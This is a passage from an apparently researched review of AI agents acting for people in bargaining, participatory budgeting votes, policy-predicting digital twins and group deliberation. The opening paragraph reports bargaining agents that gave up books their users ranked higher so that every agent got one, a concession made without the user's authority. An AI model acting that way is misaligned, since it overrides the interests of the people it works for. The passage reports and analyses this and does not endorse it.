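The instruction to be considerate also came from the experimenters. According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. A user who wanted to be generous would approve, but for anyone else the agent made a concession it had no authority to make. A signed mandate could state in advance how much the agent may concede for fairness. The counterparty would still depend on the user agreeing to such a term, so any minimum standard of honesty would have to come from the developer or the law.

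Anthropic's report on the book market compares agents with human brokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams. According to Colliander, the report suggests that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their client. Those requirements would mainly protect the client. Certifying that an agent is honest with counterparties would require a reliable way to detect false claims. Liu's benchmark includes a procedure for this but does not yet report results from it.

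## AI ballots in participatory budgeting

Several experiments have tested AI ballots in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects a fixed budget should pay for. They mostly compare people's own ballots with those of AI personas, language models that receive a voter's profile and answer as that voter. Unlike bad bargaining, which usually costs the user money, a bad vote by an agent may change nothing, because one ballot rarely decides the result, or it may deprive a whole group of the outcome it wanted.

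### Ballots and counting rules

On an approval ballot, voters tick the projects they support, often up to a limit. On a ranking ballot, they put projects in order. On a points ballot, they divide a fixed number of points between projects, so they can show that they want one much more than another. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had about 1,800 people vote in mock elections using six formats. People who approved a limited number of projects voted fastest. They also felt better able to express their preferences than people who divided points, although a points ballot contains more information. An AI could fill in a long points ballot without getting tired, but it would need to know how strongly its user feels about each project.

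According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), most cities count votes greedily, funding projects from most votes to fewest and skipping any that cost more than the money left. Some cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland have instead used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. Voters can spend their part only on projects they voted for, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it together.

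To decide which project to fund next, the method calculates a price, ρ, for each one. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) defines it as the number that satisfies

Σ min(bᵢ, ρuᵢ) = c,

where c is the project's cost, bᵢ is what voter i has left to spend and uᵢ is how much voter i values the project. On an approval ballot, uᵢ can simply be 1 for supporters and 0 for everyone else, so ρ is the most that any supporter has to pay. The method funds the project with the lowest ρ, deducts the payments and repeats until supporters can't afford any of the remaining projects.

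Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six support projects A and B, which cost 50 each, and the other four support C, which costs 40. Greedy counting funds A and B, which have six votes each, and C's supporters get nothing. Under equal shares, each voter controls 10. A and B tie for the lowest cost per supporter, at 8.33, compared with 10 for C. If alphabetical order breaks the tie, A wins. Its supporters then have 10 left between them, too little to fund B. C's supporters spend their full 10 each to fund C, so every voter gets one project they voted for.

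The Swiss city of Aarau used the method of equal shares in 2023 to allocate 50,000 francs. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 17 of the 33 projects won, while greedy counting would have funded only seven. Two expensive projects, the third and sixth most popular, lost to 12 cheaper ones, and the result satisfied the preferences of 75% of citizens, compared with 50% under greedy counting. After the vote, more residents than before preferred the new method and thought it fairer.

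### When one wrong ballot matters

Suppose an AI votes for one of C's supporters and wrongly leaves C out. The other three supporters control only 30, so C loses. Greedy counting still funds A and B. Other mistakes affect only the greedy result:

| | Greedy counting | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All ballots correct | A and B | A and C |
| One supporter of C loses their vote for C | A and B | A |
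| Three supporters of B lose their votes for B | A and C | A and C |

An error can therefore change the result under either rule. Under greedy counting, an error matters if it changes the order of projects near the point where the money runs out. Under equal shares, it matters if a project's supporters can no longer pay for it. Project C is vulnerable under equal shares because its supporters have exactly enough money to pay for it.

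Equal shares can leave money unspent, so Aarau added a completion step. It raises every voter's share a little at a time and recounts after each increase, stopping before the winners would cost more than the real budget. In the example, this step would fund C, because three supporters with 14 each could pay for it. If C lost a second supporter, the step would fund B instead.

The example also shows why fidelity to a voter differs from fidelity to the group's result. If an AI filled in all ten ballots and made only the mistake about C, it would get 29 of 30 choices right, yet four people would lose the only project they wanted. If it instead swapped Ines's and Tom's ballots, it could misrepresent both of them completely without changing which projects win.

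### Students' ballots and two early models

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, used the ballots of 180 university students who had voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 francs in Zurich, choosing from 24 projects that differed in district, type and cost. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2, both from 2023, and had each model cast 180 ballots. They compared four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five and dividing ten points.

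The students' overall ranking of the projects changed little with the ballot format. On average, the rankings from two formats agreed on the order of about 90% of project pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.81), compared with about 86% for GPT-4 and 73% for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 also often assigned more than the ten points allowed.

The order of the list affected both models. When Yang and colleagues reversed it, LLaMA-2's overall ranking did not resemble the original (tau −0.2). GPT-4's ranking changed less, but it changed markedly when they kept the projects in place and reversed only the ID numbers. Neither model simply favoured projects at the top. The models gave convincing reasons for individual ballots, so a user reading them would not have noticed the problem. The students all saw the same order, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more consistent.

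Giving the models personas brought their ballots closer to the students' own. Yang and colleagues built the personas from the students' answers about their district, the types of project they liked and how much cost mattered to them. They scored each pair of ballots, the student's and the AI's, by dividing the number of projects on both by the number on at least one. With personas, the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for LLaMA-2. Two random ballots of five projects would score 0.13 on average. A score of 0.30 means that the student and the AI agreed on roughly two projects out of five.

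However, GPT-4 followed the profiles too literally. Students typically gave nearly half their votes to projects that matched their own district or favourite type, and GPT-4's personas gave an even larger share. Yang and colleagues suggest that people also vote for what would benefit others. An agent that votes strictly by its user's stated interests would make the user look more selfish than they are.

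The AI ballots were also too similar to one another. When students could approve as many projects as they liked, they chose between two and all 24, while GPT-4 mostly chose about five. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, where 1 means no projects in common. The match between GPT-4's overall ranking and the students' fell only slightly, from a tau of 0.39 to 0.37. But random variety doesn't represent minorities, because a small group needs votes for its own project and random votes would mostly go to others.

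### Aarau's voters and their AI personas

In *Generative AI voting*, a much larger study based on real votes, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created over 50,000 AI personas and simulated 363 elections. The simulations repeated only a few real votes with different models, voter information, ballot formats and counting rules. In 21 of them, personas of American survey respondents chose between presidential candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Another 207 used a survey in Aarau about five hypothetical projects, and 135 used the city's actual vote. The evidence about real budgeting therefore comes from one city, where 505 of the 1,703 voters had given enough information about themselves to create a persona.

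The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They looked at which of two options a person preferred and checked whether the AI's ballot showed the same preference. The match was much worse when there were more options:

| Vote | Options | Match with people's own ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
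| Aarau's actual vote | 33 | 5.7% |

These figures are not comparable with the 61% in Project Swap, because the agents there ranked every book. An AI ballot that names a few of 33 projects leaves most pairs tied, and ties earn no credit. Even so, 5.7% is very low. If the score is the share of a person's preferences that the AI reproduced, an AI that approved five projects at random would score about 13% (5/33 × 28/32). The AI ballots must have named very few projects, chosen them badly, or both.

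The winning projects matched much better. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the winners chosen by AI ballots matched those chosen by people's own ballots by 69.9% on average. Majumdar and colleagues report that this was 31.6% higher than under greedy counting. A conventional prediction program predicted both individual ballots and winners slightly better than the language models did, so a city wanting such predictions wouldn't necessarily need a language model.

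The most useful information in the personas was what kinds of project people said they supported. Leaving it out reduced the match by 18.1%, while leaving out political interests reduced it by 3.5%. This is encouraging for personal agents because users can easily state and correct such preferences.

Majumdar and colleagues also looked for biases behind the AI's errors. They trained a program to predict from people's traits how well an AI ballot would match their own, then measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Support for families, public spaces and the environment helped predict good matches, while support for elderly people helped predict poor ones. In the American elections, the AI represented left-leaning voters better, and being white was associated with errors.

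The researchers link these traits to known biases in human thinking. They attribute the results for families and elderly people to emotional reactions, and the result for public spaces to a preference for quick benefits. They based these explanations on earlier literature and did not test them directly, so the results are better evidence of which voters the AI tended to misread than of why.

### Whether fair counting absorbs the errors

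Majumdar and colleagues think equal shares withstands AI errors because cheap projects need few supporters. In Aarau, each voter's share was about 29 francs. A 500-franc project could win with as few as 18 supporters, while a 25,000-franc water playground needed at least 852, half of all voters, even if they had spent nothing on other projects. A cheap project with many more supporters than it needs can lose most of them to AI errors and still win.

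Experiments with people's own ballots support this explanation. When Majumdar and colleagues removed half of Aarau's voters at random, the list of winners changed by an average of 1.9 projects under equal shares and 3.6 under greedy counting. Fairstein and colleagues found that counting only a quarter to half of the ballots rarely changed the winners under equal shares. The ballot format also made little difference. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) confirms this with data from real elections, where converting point ballots to approval ballots changed the results much less under equal shares than under greedy counting.

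Part of the advantage of equal shares comes from having more winners. It selected 17 of Aarau's 33 projects, while the greedy method selected seven. If AI ballots picked the same numbers of projects at random, they would get about half of the equal shares winners right, but only about a fifth of the greedy winners. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. Even this may overstate the advantage, because they kept the most popular winners under equal shares, which errors are probably least likely to remove.

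In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about which rule is more robust. They randomly added and removed approvals in data from real elections and measured how many changes it took before the result differed at least half of the time. Greedy counting withstood more changes on average than equal shares or Phragmén's rule. In one Polish vote from 2019, changing 0.24% of the approvals was enough to change the result more often than not.

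The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Boehmer and colleagues count any change to the list of winners, and a longer list has more projects that can change. If one of Aarau's 17 winners lost its place, the result would count as changed even though the other 16 remained. Equal shares may therefore preserve more of the list but still be more likely to lose a project. Preserving the rest of the list does little for the people who wanted that project, as with C's supporters in the example.

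Pournaras writes in a December 2025 summary of the research that AI errors do not significantly influence results under fair voting methods. This is too strong, because a match of about 70% means that AI ballots still produced some wrong winners. Even a perfect match would only preserve the fairness of Aarau's result, which came from the counting rule.

Boehmer and colleagues recommend testing the robustness of every participatory budgeting result, which would be especially useful if AI cast some of the ballots. A city could estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, simulate similar mistakes in the ballots, and see which winning projects sometimes lose. It could then ask the affected voters to check their ballots, or spend leftover money on projects that narrowly lost.

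### Errors that a count can't cancel

Boehmer and colleagues' test uses random errors, which partly cancel out in a large election, but AI errors may all be in the same direction. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tests this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Llama 3.1. It again uses American presidential elections, so its results don't show whether newer models are better at filling in ballots with dozens of projects.

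For the 2020 election, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly, and its estimate of the Democratic share of the total vote was off by 3.1 percentage points. But in all three elections it was tested on, it overestimated Republican support among men and Democratic support among women, so the gap it predicted between them was roughly three times the real one. Its estimate of the Democratic share among men was between 8.5 and 10.6 points too low. The errors for men and women largely cancelled out in the total, which made the overall estimate much more accurate than the estimates for each group.

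Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for over 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made some errors worse. Its overestimate of the Democratic share among Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although this group had only 89 voters.

Removing information from the profiles sometimes worked better. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, Claude's largest error for men or women fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points. Leaving out education reduced the largest error between education groups from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Neither change significantly reduced the accuracy of individual predictions. But leaving out race made Claude underestimate Black voters' support for the Democrats by 18.5 points, whereas its earlier estimate was within one point. Hiding a trait can therefore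 make the results worse, as with the agents that recommended flights and insurance.

In participatory budgeting, such stereotypes could take votes from projects with unexpected supporters. If an AI assumed that older people don't want a skate park, it would repeatedly leave the park off the ballots of those who do. Equal shares couldn't restore those votes, though it could still fund the park if enough other people supported it.

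### A wrong ballot or none

Majumdar and colleagues are mainly interested in AI ballots for people who would like to take part but don't vote. Nobody knows how real abstainers would have voted, so the researchers used 252 people who had voted in Aarau and answered surveys before and after. They picked out those who resembled likely abstainers, with little engagement, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They then removed this group's ballots, replaced some or all of the ballots with AI ones and compared the results.

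The measure is the share of the lost match that the AI ballots restored. For example, if the result without the missing voters was an 80% match with the original, and AI ballots raised this to 90%, they would have recovered half of the loss. Under equal shares, AI ballots for 94 of the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters. Representing likely abstainers had a modest advantage in the number of projects corrected, averaging 0.71 more under equal shares and 0.47 more under greedy counting.

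AI ballots for abstainers are most useful when missing votes change the result, which happens less often under the method of equal shares. In the survey with five projects, this method chose the same winners with or without the likely abstainers, so AI ballots weren't needed to restore the original result. Everyone in this experiment had voted in reality, and people who never vote may be harder to represent.

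In a choice between two candidates, an AI ballot that is right 84.5% of the time gives the person's favourite an average advantage of 0.69 votes (0.845 − 0.155). Abstaining gives neither candidate an advantage. On this measure, an AI ballot is better than none if it is right more than half the time for that particular person. An AI that meets this threshold on average across all voters can still be wrong more than half the time for some of them.

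With more options, a wrong ballot can also do harm merely by leaving out a project the person supports. Suppose C costs 33 in the earlier example and one of its four supporters abstains. The nine remaining voters control 11.11 each, so C's other three supporters have 33.33 and can pay for it. If an AI instead casts a ballot for the absent person and leaves C out, there are ten voters with 10 each. The three supporters then have only 30, so C loses and the absent person is worse off than if no ballot had been cast for them.

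An agent can also learn from someone's past votes instead of a profile. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of 20 voters who made 50 decisions in a row. The agents were simple programs that learned from each voter's past approvals and voted only when that person was absent. Three of the four counting rules tested are designed to let minorities win some decisions over time. Under these three rules, using agents instead of blank ballots for absent voters generally made influence more equal and shortened the longest periods in which a voter got nothing they wanted.

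The agents' results stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time. Beyond that, the agents had too few votes to learn from, so people who vote least would get the least accurate agents. The simulation also favoured the agents, because its voters chose by the same kind of formula the agents used to predict them. Real voters change their minds and care about things a list of a project's features leaves out.

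Majumdar and colleagues say AI representation would not be relevant or even desirable for people who abstain as a protest or because they don't want to influence the decision. An agent can't tell from a missing ballot why someone didn't vote, so it would need permission beforehand to vote in their absence.

AI could also help people vote without casting the ballot for them. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini as an adviser on German parties. For just under 70% of voters, Gemini recommended the same party as a model that compared their views with experts' estimates of the parties' positions. Its advice improved the match between votes and views most among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. But it recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the expert-based model did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die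 Linke and BSW. Voters could reject a bad recommendation, but those who know little about the parties would be less likely to notice one.

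## Predicting a citizen's policy choices from a profile

An AI that could fill in ballots accurately would let people vote on far more questions than they have time for now. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a digital twin, a software agent that predicts how its owner would vote on every bill before parliament. The owner would answer surveys and correct the twin's mistakes, and could choose to share data such as what they read and buy. Hidalgo wants these systems to start as experiments whose results have no legal force.

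The proposal is a response to low participation. Madrid let residents decide online how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people have ways to vote but lack the time and attention to use them. Elections also make people choose between whole packages of policies. Someone who likes one candidate's tax plan and another's school policy can't vote for both, but their twin could support each separately.

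### Brazilian voters and 67 proposals

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints the study with further details. The data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw two policy proposals at a time, mostly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. A volunteer might choose between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies, for example. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between 67 proposals. Each made about 33 choices on average, out of 2,211 possible pairs, which left most pairs to predict.

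The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. For each choice made by someone in the first half, they wrote a prompt containing the person's age, sex, education, location and political ideology, the two proposals, and the person's answer. They added a copy with the proposals swapped to offset order effects. They fine-tuned six models on these prompts, adjusting each model's internal values so that its answers better fit the examples. The models then predicted the choices of people in the second half from their descriptions.

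Meta's LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7% of these choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon predicted between 69 and 71% correctly, and guessing would get 50%. These models are all small or old, so current ones might do better.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models had learned something beyond party lines, since they beat the rule in 21 of the 24 combinations of voter, programme and model. They were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

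The models may not have learned about individuals, though. They were given no choices by anyone in the second half, so they would make the same predictions for two people with the same description. Much of their accuracy may come from learning which proposals are generally popular. This fits the finding that their estimates of the group's overall opinion hardly depended on which personal details they received. The study doesn't include a tougher baseline that ignores the voter and picks whichever proposal won more often in the first half.

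All six models predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurately for college-educated people than for others. The data contained more liberals, but the researchers trained on equal numbers from each group for this comparison, so the imbalance doesn't explain the gap. Three models were slightly more accurate for younger people. Some models were more accurate for men and others for women.

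### When individual errors cancel out

Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether predictions could extend a small sample to the whole group. They measured each proposal's popularity by its win rate,

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j. If people chose a proposal in 30 of the 40 pairs in which it appeared, its win rate is 75%. The researchers then compared a sample's win rates with those of all 267 participants using R², the square of the correlation between them, which is 100% when one set perfectly predicts the other.

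A random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, gave an R² of around 30%. Each proposal appeared in only about 13 of their choices, so chance strongly affected the win rates. When the researchers trained models on this sample and added predictions for about 50 more people, R² rose to around 75%. With a quarter of participants in the sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points to R². The predictions helped mostly when the sample included less than 30% of participants.

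As with Claude's election predictions, a total can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a bill, and their agents cast 20 of the 100 votes wrongly:

| Agents' errors | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| 10 supporters vote against, 10 opponents vote for | 60 | 40 |
| 12 supporters vote against, 8 opponents vote for | 56 | 44 |
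| 20 supporters vote against | 40 | 60 |

The agents are right about 80% of voters in each of the last three rows. In the second row, errors in opposite directions cancel out completely. In the third, the agents are wrong about a fifth of each side, which narrows the majority without reversing it. In the last row, every error goes the same way, so the bill fails.

Prediction errors are sometimes one-sided. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), about 45% of American participants supported increased deportations, but 74% of their digital twins opposed them, so at most 26% of the twins supported the policy. This happened even though the researchers had built each twin from one person's answers to hundreds of questions.

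The Brazilian result is better evidence for using AI to supplement opinion polls than for letting it vote on people's behalf. A government that wants to know how popular a policy is needs only an accurate total, but an AI that votes for someone has to get that person's choices right. The 267 volunteers were also not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the study doesn't show how well the models would recover the opinions of the country as a whole.

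Gudiño-Rosero goes on to model politicians from their public records, but does not add a newer test of agents for individual citizens. Research on digital twins outside voting gives a better idea of what richer personal profiles can do.

### Why similar twins get good and bad marks

The AI simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys are also digital twins. An earlier version of their study reported that twins built only from the interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves repeated them two weeks later. On the same scale, the current twins, which use both interviews and surveys, score 92% (72.8 / 79.5), but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% (59.3 / 79.5).

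Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) came to a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used the profiles that Toubia and colleagues had collected from 2,058 Americans, with answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Digital twins based on the profiles answered the same questions.

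| | Random guessing | Twins with demographics only | Twins with full profile | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 35% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 59.2% | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 62.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

The twins with full profiles have similar scores in all three rows, but the teams calculated those scores differently. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on these survey questions, while the other two teams gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 is wrong by one step out of six, so it scores 83%. Because of this partial credit, random guessing scores around 60%, and a twin can do fairly well by choosing answers near the middle of the scale.

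Peng and colleagues also checked whether the twins reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The correlation averaged 0.20 for twins with full profiles and 0.15 for twins with demographics only, where 1 would be perfect.

A profile can improve this correlation without improving accuracy. In their example, two people with the same demographics rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 for both people, while twins given full profiles answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins with full profiles show which person gave the higher rating.

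Whether that helps in a vote depends on which ratings count as a yes vote. If a rating of 4 or more counted, the twins with full profiles would cast both votes correctly and the others would get one wrong. If a 5 were needed, the results would be reversed.

A correlation can also look high because of how researchers calculate it. The original study by Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. If nearly everyone supports cleaner rivers and opposes higher fuel taxes, twins that all give those two answers will score well on this measure, but they can't be used to identify who disagrees with the majority.

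Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, because personal information added 12.4 points to the accuracy of demographic twins in the study by Park and colleagues but only 0.2 points in the one by Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which may have made better use of the profiles. However, Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

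A more likely reason is that the profiles in the first study were more relevant to its questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many subjects that the profiles didn't cover. A voting agent might predict its owner's vote on abortion from views they have already expressed, but have little information for predicting their vote on a bill about a new technology. In the second case, asking the owner would be safer than guessing.

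### Twins that are too partisan

Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked differences between people less well on political questions than on others. The twins' answers also favoured paying taxes for everyone's healthcare, and regulating fees and surcharges, more than their owners' answers did. Errors like these could add up in a vote, as in the deportation example. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right in their own twins, so twins need not lean consistently to one side.

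But even twins without a lean can misrepresent voters by making them too partisan. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 among twins with only demographics, and 0.38 among twins with interviews and surveys. The richer profiles removed more than half of the exaggeration, but a conservative's twin would still be too likely to take the usual conservative positions. This would undermine one of the main advantages of augmented democracy, that people could support policies from different parties.

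Richer profiles also made accuracy more equal between education groups and between income groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic twins and 2.7 with full profiles, while the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points. People's own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups and 3.9 between income groups, so some of the remaining inequality may come from how consistently people answer. However, the accuracy gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

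### The case for a personal voting agent

The argument for "one person, one bot" is strongest where people face more decisions than they can study. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a first-person account of making such an agent, gives the example of California, where voters may face dozens of state and local measures. Shareholders also receive ballots every year that many find baffling. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that agents may start to represent people's views outside government, such as in votes by investment funds. Mistakes in votes outside government would still matter, but they wouldn't change the law.

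As with AI ballots for people who abstain, it is often fairer to compare an agent's predicted choices with not voting or following a party than with a careful decision by the citizen. For someone who already knows what they want, an agent that is right 75% of the time would be a poor substitute for choosing themselves.

### Views that form through taking part

One objection is that people don't have a fixed opinion on every bill for an agent to discover. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that preferences depend on the setting in which people decide, and that people develop considered views partly by hearing from others. They discuss deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens learns about an issue and debates it before answering. A weekend of this can still influence people's voting preferences a year later. An agent trained before the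 debate could faithfully represent its owner's old opinion and cast a vote the owner no longer wants.

Gudiño-Rosero adds that people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. They would then be less able to notice a bad vote or correct the profile behind it.

Hidalgo replies that twins could lead to more debate. A university or newspaper could publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on immigration or gun laws, and people could discuss the result. If a bill had 30% support, 25% opposition and 45% abstentions, lawmakers could rewrite it and try again. This is a good answer for unofficial experiments but a weaker one for binding votes, because the agents could settle the question before their owners had discussed it.

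Profiles can also go out of date when people move, have children or lose a job. The studies by Park and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues checked people's consistency after about two weeks, so they don't show how long a profile remains useful. Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving preferences an expiry date and asking people for new input from time to time, which would prevent an agent from voting for years on an old answer. But the people with the least time for politics, whom the agents are supposed to help, would be the most likely to let their profiles expire.

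### Who controls the model

A company that supplied millions of voting agents could influence elections without deceiving most of its users. Suppose a million people are split 50.5% to 49.5% in favour of a bill, and an update to the model makes 1% of all the agents switch from yes to no. The bill now loses by the same margin, although 99 people in 100 have agents that vote as before. The company might not intend this. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* notes that an AI's political advice could reflect either inequalities in its training data or values that its developers impose.

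Hidalgo proposes an open marketplace in which people choose the algorithm that predicts their policy choices and can change it at any time. They would keep their data in a personal store, either with a provider of their choice or on a home computer. The system would work more like email, which many organisations provide, than like a social network owned by one company. Hidalgo acknowledges that such systems are harder to update and improve.

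Competition between suppliers would limit the power of any one of them, but it can't correct errors they all share. The six models in the Brazilian study came from several organisations, and all were less accurate for conservatives. The majority prediction of the six was no better than individual models at estimating overall opinion.

Revel and Pénigaud also object that binding decisions by AI would not earn people's consent as elections do. Everyone can see that each ballot counts once, but nobody can easily verify that a language model has given equal weight to everyone's views. A model also can't be held responsible for its decision as an elected official can. They fear that people would defer to a system they believed was more intelligent than they were, and so give up control over it.

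Their argument is mainly about AI that combines many people's opinions into one judgement. Personal agents avoid part of the problem, because ordinary software can count their ballots one by one. But it is hard to check how an agent turned its owner's profile into a ballot. Letting the owner check the ballot before it counts would help, though it would take time. Without such checks, many people might appear to take part while their agents misrepresent them. *Habermolt (2026)* raises the same risk about agents that deliberate for their users.

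The last difficulty is privacy. A good twin requires a lot of information about its owner's politics, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government could use the same information to monitor or manipulate people. The thesis's suggestions include collecting less of it, since a few demographic details can be enough to estimate overall opinion, and building twins of elected representatives from public records, without using citizens' data.

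Collecting less data makes sense for estimating public opinion, but it would make a personal agent much worse. In a test by Park and colleagues, AI twins given only demographic details matched the person they represented on 61% of answers and matched a twin with no information about anyone on 75%. For twins given interviews and surveys, the figures were 73% and 64%. An agent with a sparse profile would protect its owner's privacy, but its votes would mostly reflect the model's default opinions.

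## AI representatives in group deliberation

An agent that takes part in a deliberation has to help write the options, not just choose between them as a voting agent does. Suppose residents are discussing whether to close a street to cars. Mara supports the idea, but her shop needs deliveries. Her agent would have to state her view, notice that a draft statement leaves out deliveries, object, and judge whether "deliveries before 10 a.m." would be good enough for her. A model that predicts people's policy choices might correctly predict that she favours the closure but miss her concern about deliveries, which is what she most wanted to raise.

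### What people do when they speak for themselves

The closest human comparison comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings as votes to choose the leading statements, which participants then ranked themselves. They criticised the winner, the system revised it, and they ranked the new versions.

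In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and earned a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time.

AI mediation also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points. Agreement didn't change in another 75 groups, where people only read and rated each other's opinions. Those groups had no conversation, so the comparison can't show whether AI mediation works better than an ordinary discussion.

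Participants often changed their minds during the process. In 30% of discussions, they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's. In two thirds of discussions, they thought the final statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. These results support Revel and Pénigaud's concern that an agent may keep defending an opinion its user no longer holds.

The criticisms mattered most to people in the minority, who made up 29% of the average divided group. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, meaning the statement lay 36% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. If an agent approved the first draft too readily, a minority user could lose this extra influence.

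### Training a model to criticise drafts

Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write these criticisms, using data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people. They trained on 1,332 of the discussions and tested on the rest, with no person or question appearing in both sets. The models' input was the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the same person had written about other questions. Training raised the probability that the models would produce the criticism the person had actually written.

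The researchers compared a small model and one 30 times larger, each with and without this training. In one discussion, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model made the same point in different words. The larger untrained model questioned whether the tax should exist at all. The smaller trained model agreed with the draft and left out the warning.

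Models given a person's writing on other questions predicted that person's criticism much better than models given only the current discussion and demographic details. Adding demographics to the writing made almost no difference.

In simplified form, Jarrett and colleagues measure the effect of replacing a person with an agent as

D = max over τ of | E[g(ω) | person takes part] − E[g(ω) | agent takes part] |,

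where ω is the final statement, g is how much participants approve of it, E stands for the average over repeated discussions, and τ is the procedure that turns people's contributions into a statement. A perfect representative has a D of zero under every procedure considered, whatever words it uses. For example, "don't drive rich people away" and "keep the rate competitive" could lead to the same revision.

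The trained models passed this test or came close, but the researchers tried only one procedure, a version of the Habermas Machine. Because this procedure tended to ignore unusual criticisms, an agent for someone with little influence could pass easily. Suppose four people want a wealth tax and Mara opposes it outright. If the mediator ignores her objection, the final statement will be the same whether her agent writes "I oppose this" or "I agree". Mara would dislike it equally, so D would be zero and even the agent that wrote "I agree" would pass. If the mediator had to mention every objection, the two agents would lead to different statements.

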